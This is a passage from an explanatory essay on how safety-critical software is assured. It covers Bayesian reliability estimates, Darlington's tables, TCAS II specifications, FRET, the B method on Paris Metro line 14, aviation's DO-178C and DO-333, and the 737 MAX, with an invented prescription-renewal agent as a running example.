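Before a driverless car goes on the road, engineers review its design, run simulations and test its brakes. The 3/*n* rule leaves out this evidence, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. However, a full prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and few assessors can justify so much detail. When a record contains no failures, the details they made up can determine the result.

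Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some strict engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever is least favourable to the claim that the assessor wants to make, namely that the rate is no higher than *p*. For a clean record, the least favourable prior gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate only just worse than *p*, since a system that narrowly misses the target is the bad system most likely to have a clean record. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is at least

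θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the human death rate, with an engineering goal a hundred times stricter. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that it was as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million, well above the 275 million that the classical method requires.

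The same formula applies to the renewal agent. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure before the trial that the agent makes at most one bad renewal per million. After 10,000 clean transcripts, she can be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below about 76 per million. If she starts only 10 per cent sure, that limit is about 515 per million.

The initial 90 per cent must come from evidence other than the transcripts, which the formula already counts. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, and past experience shows how often systems verified that way proved sound. The renewal agent's equivalent would be a small program that blocks any drug outside the approved list. Engineers need the list and a written rule to verify that program, so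 a specification that supplies both can justify more confidence from the same clean record.

The assessor cannot use this method to support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the car runs without a death. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown how heavily the conclusion depends on the prior when the target is far beyond the length of the test. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours, an assessor essentially has to believe it at the start.

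Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much further testing a car would need if its software were updated after it had completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs none. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if she is 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed. A developer who can show that an update left the verified safety checks intact has a much better argument for 99 per cent confidence.

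## Did tables and state machines help regulators approve safety software?

A written rule helps an assessor only if it is the right rule, and specifications are often wrong or incomplete. *Out of control* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. The primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44 per cent of them, changes after commissioning in 20 per cent, and design and implementation in 15 per cent, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small, and HSE used cases to show that obvious defects were preventable, so the shares may not hold elsewhere.

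Lutz reached a similar conclusion about spacecraft in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), which examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager probes and 122 from Galileo. Engineers had found all of them late, during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each error to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the process that had let it happen. Apart from faults at the interfaces between components, the usual mistake was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, a requirement was missing. Lutz recommended using formal specifications alongside the prose ones.

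Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023. She judged, with hindsight, that 40 per cent involved missing code, often because nobody had foreseen the situation. In 2007, for example, computers on F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line, or whether realistic testing was a better way to find the problem. No notation will make an engineer think of the date line, but a good one can reveal that nobody has decided what happens when two known conditions occur together.

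### Darlington's finished software

Darlington is a four-reactor nuclear power station east of Toronto. Each reactor has two independent emergency shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). In 1982 the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, decided with the regulator's agreement to use computers to determine when to trigger the shutdown systems, which no Canadian plant had done before.

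By the late 1980s Ontario Hydro, much like the invented renewal company, had finished and heavily tested its software, but its requirements documents were not detailed enough. *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired member of the verification team, lists the regulator's concerns in 1987. Many design documents did not exist, and the regulator lacked confidence in the product, the process and the people. Nobody had an agreed, measurable definition of acceptable engineering for such software or could quantify its reliability.

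More testing would not have satisfied the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis, who had run the division that assessed the software, compares testing software with testing a reactor's containment building. If the building withstands 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can expect it to withstand every lower pressure too. But a program can give the right answer for two very similar inputs and the wrong one for an input between them, so Asmis calls software testing "purely anecdotal". That description is fair for any particular untested input, but too harsh for what testing shows about failure rates.

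The regulator turned for advice to David Parnas, a computer scientist who had developed ways of documenting software in tables. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure he proposed for each shutdown system:

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of the required behaviour, using existing documents and experts' knowledge of the reactors.
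2. A team of analysts worked out what each subprogram in the code did and recorded it in tables.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether each mathematical difference would change the system's behaviour.
4. The companies presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough, which an independent consultant moderated.

Kelly says that Ontario Hydro agreed "reluctantly". It had already tried another verification method, which the regulator had found inadequate.

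### What the tables contained

Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, reproduce several tables from a later version of the software. One concerns a setpoint for neutron power, called "Abnormal 1", which operators select or cancel with a pair of push buttons:

| "On" button | "Off" button | Abnormal 1 setpoint is |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | Unchanged |
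| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

Tables like this had to obey two rules. If *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the conditions in the rows, then

*C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ are never both true, for any two different rows, and

*C*₁ or *C*₂ or … or *C*ₙ is always true.

The first rule, disjointness, prevents two rows from giving conflicting answers. The second, completeness, ensures that some row always applies. An engineer who wrote "the On button requests the setpoint and the Off button cancels it" might never notice that this doesn't specify what happens when someone presses both. In the table, the missing row would be obvious, and a program can check for it.

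The same check would have helped the renewal company. A table with one column for "over 80" and another for "new symptoms" has four rows, so somebody would have had to decide what the agent should do for a healthy 84-year-old. But the table would not have shown that kidney disease also matters, because the completeness rule covers only the conditions that people thought to include.

Tables also made it easier to see what existing code did. Kelly shows a routine from the original software that averages readings from 12 detectors in groups of three. The code deals with one reading at a time and keeps running totals, so a reader has to follow it through many passes. For each group, the result is roughly this:

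| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one reading is usable, and the total is within its limits | A scaled average of the usable readings |
| Anything else | A fixed default value |

An analyst can compare these two rows with the required behaviour without following the running totals. The real tables were far longer. Kelly estimates that this routine's 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages, and the complete set filled 24 thick binders. The teams did almost all the work by hand.

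### A licence with conditions

The regulator licensed Darlington in 1990, satisfied that the shutdown systems would work correctly and safely. But the licence was provisional, lasted for a fixed number of years and allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The regulator feared that it could not judge even a modest change without repeating the entire verification. Ontario Hydro therefore had to redesign the software soon after paying for its very expensive verification.

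Kelly estimates that the verification cost about $18 million. He multiplies 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. He also estimates that interest on the station's debts was $1.8 million a day. By these estimates, the verification cost about as much as ten days' delay, so the greater financial risk was that it would delay the licence. Wassyng and colleagues confirm that the delay in approval was extremely costly.

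Later in the talk, Kelly says that "upwards of 30M$ was spent with no increase in safety". He complains that the teams focused on whether the software met its requirements and neglected whether it met its objectives. They also ignored what he considers the real issues, including the compiler, the operating system kernel and timing.

Even if Kelly is right about safety, the exercise was not necessarily pointless. If the software was already safe, verification could not have made it safer, but the regulator still needed grounds for believing it was safe. Kelly himself concludes that correct software isn't enough and that developers must demonstrate its correctness. It is less clear whether the software was already safe. Under the heading "Misconceptions - Issues", he quotes one remark about a coding error that "did affect safety" and another about an error that would not, but does not say which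 he accepts.

Some of the neglected issues on his list matter more than others. Prokop attributed none of her 55 incidents to a compiler or an operating system, which suggests that it was reasonable to leave these out. Timing is a more serious omission. One of Prokop's cases, on the Mars Pathfinder mission in 1997, arose from the order in which the computer ran its tasks, and Wassyng and Lawford admit that their methods dealt much better with logic than with timing.

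Wassyng and colleagues reply to critics of the cost, though they do not name Kelly. They call it "quite misleading" to judge the method by its first use, when engineers had to reconstruct the requirements for software that already existed. Lawford and Wassyng argue elsewhere that no other formal method would have done better under those conditions. This defends tables well against other formal methods, but it doesn't show that the money was better spent on proof than on improving the operating system or the hardware, for example. Neither side is neutral, since Wassyng was a consultant to Ontario Hydro and its successor from 1989 to 2002, and Kelly had spent a year working 60 to 70 hours a week on the verification.

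### The redesign and the audit by slices

For the redesign, the engineers first wrote the requirements as tables. They then produced a design, also mostly in tables, and verified it against the requirements. Finally, they wrote the code and verified it against the design. This replaced one enormous comparison with two smaller ones. Wassyng and Lawford call the second comparison "remarkably straightforward", because programmers had followed fixed rules for turning tables into code. The new software for the first shutdown system had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines, including comments.

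The engineers also prepared for the changes that the first licence had prohibited. They listed the changes they expected and designed the software so that each would affect only one module, or very few. They specified constants as ranges and verified the software for the whole range, so an engineer could later change a value within its range without a new verification. Unlike a count of clean runs, this kind of evidence remains valid after some updates.

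Once development was complete, the regulator's staff picked a "slice" of the software and had the developers walk them through it, instead of re-examining everything. The developers couldn't predict which slice the staff would choose, so they had to be ready to defend all of the software. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this as a model for certification, provided that the regulator has first satisfied itself about the people and the process. Otherwise, one good slice is little evidence that the rest is good. The approach also depends on traceability from the requirements to the code.

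Wassyng and colleagues do not give a cost for the redesign, so it is hard to judge how much cheaper the second verification was. Still, the regulator accepted a system that engineers could change, and did so after inspecting a sample of the work, neither of which had been possible in 1990.

### State machines for collision avoidance

Darlington's regulator asked for tables after the software was complete. For TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, the authorities wanted to improve the specification itself. TCAS II, the predecessor of ACAS X, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells the pilot to climb or descend if one comes dangerously close. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) includes both TCAS II and Darlington among its 12 case studies.

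The existing description of TCAS II relied heavily on pseudocode, an informal imitation of a program. Pseudocode mixes what a system must do with one way of doing it, which makes it hard for pilots and engineers to review. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues wrote a replacement in a new notation, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), which they describe in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1994). An industry group started an English version at about the same time but abandoned it as too difficult. The FAA adopted the RSML version.

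In a state machine for TCAS II, one state might be "no threat" and another "threat". RSML sets out the condition for each move in an "AND/OR table". An invented example for the renewal agent, with the condition for moving from "considering" to "referred", would look like this:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is over 80 | True | Either |
| Her last kidney test is over a year old | True | Either |
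| She takes a blood thinner and reports bleeding | Either | True |

The agent refers the patient if everything in at least one column holds. In logical notation, the condition is (*a* and *b*) or *c*. Leveson and her colleagues started with formulas like this but switched to tables because the aviation experts who had to review the document disliked the formulas.

In *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), Heimdahl and Leveson describe a program that applies essentially the two Darlington rules to RSML. For each state and triggering event, it checks that no two moves are possible at once and that the specification always provides a response. The program found real gaps and conflicts in the TCAS II requirements, but it also raised false alarms because it treated comparisons between numbers as unrelated facts. Such a program might report a conflict that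 arises only when an aircraft is both above 2,000 feet and below 1,000 feet.

These checks look at one step at a time. To find problems that develop over several steps, *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) used model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. The researchers translated part of the TCAS II requirements into the input language of a model checker called SMV. The checker found situations in which the requirements allowed more than one outcome, and it produced counterexamples to some properties that the researchers had expected to hold. A counterexample is a sequence of events that leads to a violation, so an expert can follow it and decide whether it matters. Some of the counterexamples may have been impossible in practice, because the researchers had simplified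 the model of other aircraft.

The FAA's decision to adopt RSML is good evidence that experts found the specification useful. The model checking is weaker evidence that it helped regulators approve the software, because researchers checked a preliminary version of the requirements, and not as part of certification. But it does show that human reviewers can miss errors in a specification of this form, and that a program can find some of them.

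### Whether reviewers can read the notation

A regulator can't validate a specification that its experts don't understand. The tables from the first Darlington verification used special symbols to mark kinds of variable, and arrows or accents to distinguish old values from new ones. When Wassyng and Lawford's team tried to present requirements in that notation, nuclear engineers found them "close to unreadable".

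The team removed the symbols and, on a newcomer's suggestion, turned the tables sideways to read from left to right. They also replaced many formulas with phrases such as "Abnormal 1 setpoint is requested", and defined each phrase precisely in its own table. The engineers then accepted the notation. Wassyng and Lawford came to believe that such presentation mattered about as much as the mathematics.

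Formal experiments are rarer than anecdotes, but they also suggest that layout matters. Finney, Fenton and Fedorec (1999) gave 65 students specifications in Z, a notation based on set theory. The students understood a specification better when it was divided into sections of about 20 lines than when it was a single block, but smaller sections brought no clear benefit. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (2002), Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested computer scientists and aerospace engineers on six features of notations like RSML, including how the notations express conditions. They described their study as a preliminary exploration.

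Experiments like these mostly measure whether people can answer questions about what is on the page. A safety reviewer also has to notice what is missing, a skill that is harder to test and that Lutz's figures suggest is more important.

Reviewers can also confidently misread a precise document. The Darlington requirements stated how often the software had to respond to changes in certain inputs, but did not clearly cover some intermediate calculations. One group inferred that any delay was acceptable in those calculations, while another inferred that no delay was acceptable. The designers produced something significantly different from what the verifiers expected. According to Wassyng and Lawford, each group cited the document's mathematical precision to support its reading.

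### Sentences that a program can translate

Most engineers still write requirements in English. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), who worked at Rolls-Royce, offered them a compromise in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax*, or EARS. An author chooses from a few sentence patterns, which the renewal agent can illustrate:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Always true | The agent shall record every decision. |
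| During a state | While a physician is reviewing a prescription, the agent shall not renew it. |
| After an event | When a patient requests a renewal, the agent shall check the drug list. |
| Unwanted situation | If the pharmacy database does not respond, then the agent shall refer the request. |
| Optional feature | Where the patient's app has a camera, the agent shall ask for a photograph of the bottle. |

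Mavin and his colleagues tried the patterns on airworthiness rules for jet-engine control systems and judged the rewritten requirements clearer and less ambiguous. The fourth pattern is particularly useful because it prompts writers to think about failures. But EARS constrains only sentence structure, so a writer can still produce a vague requirement such as "the agent shall respond appropriately".

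NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) goes further and turns structured sentences into logic. *Generation of Formal Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020) explains the method. A sentence's meaning depends on four parts: its scope (when the rule is in force), condition, timing and required response. FRET has a formula for each combination of these parts' types and inserts the requirement writer's words into it.

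Take the sentence "When bleeding is reported, the agent shall immediately refer." It has no stated scope, so it applies all the time. With *b* for "bleeding is reported" and *r* for "the agent refers", the formula is, in simplified form,

H((*b* ∧ (first ∨ Y¬*b*)) → *r*).

H means "at every moment so far", Y means "at the previous moment", and "first" is true only at the start. The formula requires the agent to refer at any moment when there is a report of bleeding that was not there the moment before. If the author wrote "within 10 minutes" instead of "immediately", the tool would use a formula that allows a later referral.

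The English wording leaves unclear whether one report of bleeding can require more than one referral, but the formula does not. Suppose a patient reports bleeding on Monday, the agent refers her, and she asks for another renewal on Tuesday while the report is still on file. The formula does not require a second referral, because *b* was already true. If clinicians want one, they need the stricter rule H(*b* → *r*), which applies at every moment when the report is on file. Whoever writes the specification can compare the two rules and choose one before the agent encounters such a patient.

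An error in the translation would affect every requirement that used the same pattern, so Giannakopoulou and her colleagues tested the formulas extensively against the intended meaning of each pattern. They also had the tool produce two versions of each formula, one written in terms of the past and one in terms of the future, and proved the two were equivalent.

In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues describe applying FRET to ten test problems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Each problem consists of requirements in ordinary English and a model of a system, such as an autopilot or a monitor that compares three sensors. The team translated the requirements into FRET's language and used other programs to check the models against the resulting formulas. Some models satisfied the formulas, while the programs found counterexamples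 for others. The programs could not reach an answer for some of the more complicated mathematics.

One requirement concerns an autopilot that must "latch" a pull-up when the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits, provided that the pilot is not in control and the system has not failed. A direct translation would be

(limits exceeded ∧ pilot not in control ∧ no failure) → pull up.

This formula requires the autopilot to pull up only while the limits are exceeded. "Latch" suggests that it should continue afterwards, but the sentence does not include a condition for stopping. An engineer who knows the aircraft has to add that condition because the model checker cannot supply it.

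## When has a formal specification replaced testing?

Darlington's engineers verified software that they had already tested heavily. In the 1990s, the builders of a driverless metro line in Paris relied on proof in place of unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. They used the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical description of what the software must do and then prove each step from that description to the code.

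### How the B method works

Jean-Raymond Abrial, a French computer scientist, devised the B method in the 1980s. Dehbonei and Mejia's *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994) explains how the manufacturer GEC Alsthom used it. An engineer first writes an abstract model containing variables, such as a train's speed, and operations that change them. The model also contains an "invariant", a condition that must hold in every state of the system. One of the paper's examples is that the emergency brake must be on whenever the train exceeds the speed limit.

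The engineer then rewrites the model in steps called refinements, each of which settles something the previous version left open. At every step, a tool generates mathematical statements called proof obligations. If they are all true, the operations preserve the invariant and the new version complies with the old one. A second program, the prover, finds most of the proofs by itself, and people guide it through the rest.

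Here is a small example, with speeds in whole kilometres per hour:

Abstract model: set *brake* to any value for which (*speed* > *limit* ⇒ *brake* = on).

Refinement: set *brake* to "on" if *speed* > *limit* − 2, and to "off" otherwise.

The arrow means "implies". The abstract model allows the train to brake early, and the refinement uses that freedom. The proof obligation is

*speed* > *limit* ⇒ *speed* > *limit* − 2,

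which is true for every pair of numbers. If the engineer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus, the statement would have been false, because a train 1 km/h over the limit would not brake. The prover would fail to prove it, and the engineer would go looking for the mistake. A tester would find the same mistake only by trying one of the two speeds just above the limit.

The last refinement is so close to ordinary code that a program can translate it into a language such as Ada. Refinements can also change how the software stores its data. In a B model of the renewal agent's drug check, the approved drugs could start as a mathematical set and end as an alphabetical list. Proving the proof obligations would establish that looking up a drug in the list always gives the same answer as checking the set.

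Dehbonei and Mejia argue that these proofs make unit tests unnecessary because the proofs cover all possible values of the variables. The proofs also cover much of what integration tests check, which is whether the pieces fit together. Functional tests remain necessary, because they compare the finished software with what the customer wants.

### Paris Metro line 14

Matra Transport, later part of Siemens, built the control system for line 14, which opened in October 1998. The figures below are Abrial's, as reported in *Formal Methods*, a 2009 survey of industrial projects by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues. They cover the safety-critical software, about a third of the total, for line 14 and a later shuttle at Roissy airport.

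| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human guidance | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Work on those proofs, in person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On line 14, people therefore guided about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 15 per working day.

Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, state that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in later testing or in more than 20 years of operation. They work for ClearSy, which develops the B tool the project used. Leuschel (2021), who also develops tools for B, adds in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* that the software was still at version 1.0.

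The line's operator, RATP, did its own checks rather than rely on the builder's proofs. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how RATP modelled the safety functions again with a different method and ran more than 5,000 tests on the line's control equipment, connected to a simulator of the surroundings. Its team raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions. The builder corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

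Both accounts can be true. RATP's team worked in parallel with the builder, so it may have found the anomalies before the proofs were complete. Some anomalies may also have come from mistakes in the specification, which the code would have reproduced. Boulanger and Gallardo do not sort the anomalies by cause. Line 14 is good evidence that proof can replace unit tests, but it doesn't show that the builder didn't need an independent customer who read the specification and ran 5,000 functional tests.

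The software also needed correct data about the track, such as the positions of signals and points. Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel (2012), in *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways*, recall that the data was very difficult to prove correct because the prover was not designed to handle large tables. RATP instead ran the conversion backwards, compared the result with the original, and found a great many errors. Railway companies have since automated data checking. ClearSy's engineers say that people used to need more than six months to check 100,000 items of data against 1,000 rules, and that a program does it in minutes once somebody has written the rules formally. The renewal company's drug list would need a similar check.

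### SACEM and the Canarsie line

The Paris railways had first tried formal methods on SACEM, a system that controls train speeds on the RER A commuter line. It was meant to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two. As at Darlington, doubts arose after the code was written. The developers had proved that the code met a set of written conditions, but the certification authorities wanted evidence that the conditions were right. Engineers then derived a formal specification from the existing software, and Dehbonei and Mejia report that this produced better and more complete conditions.

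Bonvoisin, in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, says that this exercise revealed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before the system entered service in 1989. SACEM's verification therefore appears to have made the trains safer, whereas Kelly complained that Darlington's had not made the plant any safer. But validating the whole SACEM system took a lot of labour, about 100 person-years according to Woodcock and colleagues.

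The Canarsie line in New York shows where the effort goes when engineers use B from the start. Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, gives these figures from the builders:

| Task | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Writing the software requirements formally | 28 |
| Refining them into code | 9 |
| Guiding the proofs | 9 |
| Functional tests | 9 |

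Half of the effort went into stating the requirements and a sixth into proof. The on-board safety software alone was larger than all of line 14's. The builders, quoted by Leuschel, say that B is cheaper than conventional methods over the whole development. They may be right, but confirming it would require effort figures from a comparable conventional project. Proof can take a larger share of the budget. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B*, a 2017 paper on B's proof tools, describes a train controller with 160,000 proof obligations and calls proving them a substantial part of the development cost.

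According to Bonvoisin, EN 50128, the European standard for railway software at the time of his talk, "highly recommended" formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, the two highest assurance levels. Developers could use other techniques if they justified the choice. B has since spread widely in one niche, metro train control. *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) reports that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom train-control product containing code generated with B. But RATP found B poorly suited to interlocking, the logic that stops signals and points from being set for conflicting routes, partly because signalling engineers lacked the skills to use it, and turned to model checking instead.

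In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make a task about ten times faster. They also warn that B alone cannot bring software to SIL 4, because a safety case must also cover failures in the hardware that runs it.

### How aviation measures testing

Developers of airliner software usually win approval by following DO-178C, a standard that dates from 2011. It sets objectives and leaves developers to choose how to meet them. One objective, for instance, is that the code complies with the detailed requirements. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect that a failure could have:

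| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Traceability is required throughout the process. Developers link the system's requirements to high-level software requirements, those to low-level requirements, and the low-level requirements to the code. They must also be able to follow the links back up from the code, so that no code is without a purpose.

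The last column of the table describes "structural coverage". Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Brown, Delseny and colleagues explain in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that the purpose is to find missing tests, missing requirements and unneeded code. Any code the tests never reach is a sign of one of these.

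The earlier rule for referring a patient shows how the levels differ. The agent refers her if (*a* and *b*) or *c*, where *a* is being over 80, *b* is an old kidney test, and *c* is bleeding on a blood thinner. Level B needs at least two tests, one that ends in a referral and one that does not. Level A needs at least four of the eight possible combinations:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
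| True | True | False | Yes |
| False | True | False | No |
| True | False | False | No |
| True | False | True | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in *a*, the first and third only in *b*, and the last two only in *c*, so each condition has changed the outcome by itself.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, cite an estimate that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also credit the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, with a strong safety record. It was introduced in 1992, and by the time they wrote, nobody had attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly.

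### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. DO-178C has a supplement, DO-333, that says how developers can use proof in place of some reviews and tests. Structural coverage makes little sense for a proof, which considers every input at once, so developers who replace tests with proof must do four other things:

- They prove each requirement for all inputs and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
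- They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output.
- They check that no output depends on an input that the requirements do not connect to it.
- They look for code that serves no requirement, mainly by reading it.

The second task resembles the completeness rule for Darlington's tables and, as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge, cannot reveal every missing requirement either.

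Brown and colleagues, who were helping to draft the supplement, expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the program that runs on the aircraft. Engineers usually prove properties of source code, which a compiler then translates into processor instructions. To get credit for the proof, they must show that the translation preserved those properties. They must also check that each formula is equivalent to the English requirement it came from, or stricter.

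A valid proof is worthless if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Leuschel gives the example of a model of a text-parsing algorithm that its developers had proved completely. When he ran the model step by step with his own tool, ProB, the tool found an inconsistency in the assumptions.

The prover may also have a bug and accept a false statement. Developers who use a tool's output as evidence generally have to "qualify" the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the purpose. A companion document, DO-330, explains how. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study of this problem by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa. Few formal tools had gone through qualification, so the researchers simulated the process for Kind 2, a model checker. They also explored a way to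 avoid qualifying such a complicated program, in which the model checker writes out its proof as a certificate and a separate program checks it. Checking a proof is usually easy even when finding it was very hard, so developers might need to qualify only the checker.

### Experience at NASA, Airbus and Dassault

In *Formal methods case studies for DO-333*, Cofer and Miller (2014) worked through three examples for NASA, all based on a two-channel flight guidance system that calculates the pitch and roll needed to keep an aircraft on its chosen course. One example uses theorem proving, in which a person guides a prover, and another uses model checking. The third uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program with ranges of values instead of single ones. For example, if a program adds two numbers between 0 and 100, the analysis calculates that the sum is between 0 and 200 and checks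 that this range fits in the memory reserved for the sum. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* page, the examples illustrate the evidence a developer could offer but are not a complete certification. They are useful as templates, but they don't show whether a regulator would have accepted the result.

Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that Airbus went further and replaced some unit tests with "unit proof" on aircraft now in service, the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as conditions on the code's inputs and outputs. A separate step produces the C code, and a prover then tries to show that the code meets the conditions. Airbus began this under DO-178B, so it had to agree the method with the certification authorities as an alternative to the standard one. It still writes the high-level requirements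 in ordinary language and tests the assembled software against them, including its timing. Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less work overall than unit testing, largely because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change, but they give no figures.

Dassault tried formal verification on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The engineers wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could break any of a few hundred assumptions in the software, most of them about the range of a number. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of these, and a prover dealt with the rest. Setting up the analysis took one expert about a month. The manual analysis it replaced had taken about a month for every release, so Dassault saved no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one.

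The saving was modest and came from replacing human analysis. Dassault had never tested for these failures because it considered such tests costly and inconclusive. Unit proof at Airbus is a better example of proof replacing tests.

### How strong is the evidence?

Most of these accounts come from companies that built the systems or sell the tools. Woodcock and colleagues tried to gather broader evidence. Between November 2007 and December 2008, they collected data on 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. For 56 of these, the data came from people who had worked on the project.

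| Effect of formal methods | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

The high quality figure may partly reflect who replied. The survey team found respondents through an open invitation and its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people who saw no value in formal methods were probably less likely to reply. The respondents also had to compare their project with one that never took place. One estimated that design had taken about 10 per cent more effort and that maintenance costs had fallen drastically, but admitted that the maintenance estimate rested on assumed fault rates. More than half of the answers on time and cost fall in the last column. Two later surveys, *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018) and one by Garavel (2020), also collect the views of professionals and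 experts, so they can't establish how much formal methods save.

Woodcock and colleagues also describe a case closer to a controlled comparison. In the 1980s the British chip maker Inmos developed a floating-point unit, the part of a processor that calculates with fractional numbers, using formal and conventional methods in parallel. The formal version was ready at least three months earlier, and Inmos estimated that each month of delay would have cost $1 million. People later found two bugs in the unit's internal code. A translation program had introduced one and an engineer's manual improvement the other, both after the stage that the proof covered. This is one pair of projects with different teams, so skill or luck may explain part of the time saved.

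In another test, Rockwell Collins hid two subtle errors in a processor's internal code before giving it to the research institute SRI to verify, to see whether proof would catch them. SRI found both. The work took more than 300 hours per instruction. On a second processor, where the team could reuse its methods, the time per instruction fell by almost a factor of ten.

Nobody in these studies randomly assigned similar projects to proof or testing, which would be very expensive, so the case for replacing unit tests with proof rests on logic and a few well-documented systems. That case is reasonably good because a proof covers inputs that no tester would try. There is much less support for dropping tests of the complete system, and even strong advocates of proof don't propose it. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues argue that testing alone can never provide enough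 evidence, but they describe proof as a complement to it.

### Software that met unsafe requirements

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

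The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. It could act again after the pilots had corrected it, and it did so repeatedly until they lost control. The software did what its requirements called for. In its safety analysis, Boeing had graded unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it.

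A proof that the code met those requirements would have succeeded. The crashes are also compatible with the record that Moy and Ledinot describe, which covers only deaths from requirements that programmers implemented wrongly. Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods cannot establish whether the software requirements capture what makes the whole system safe.

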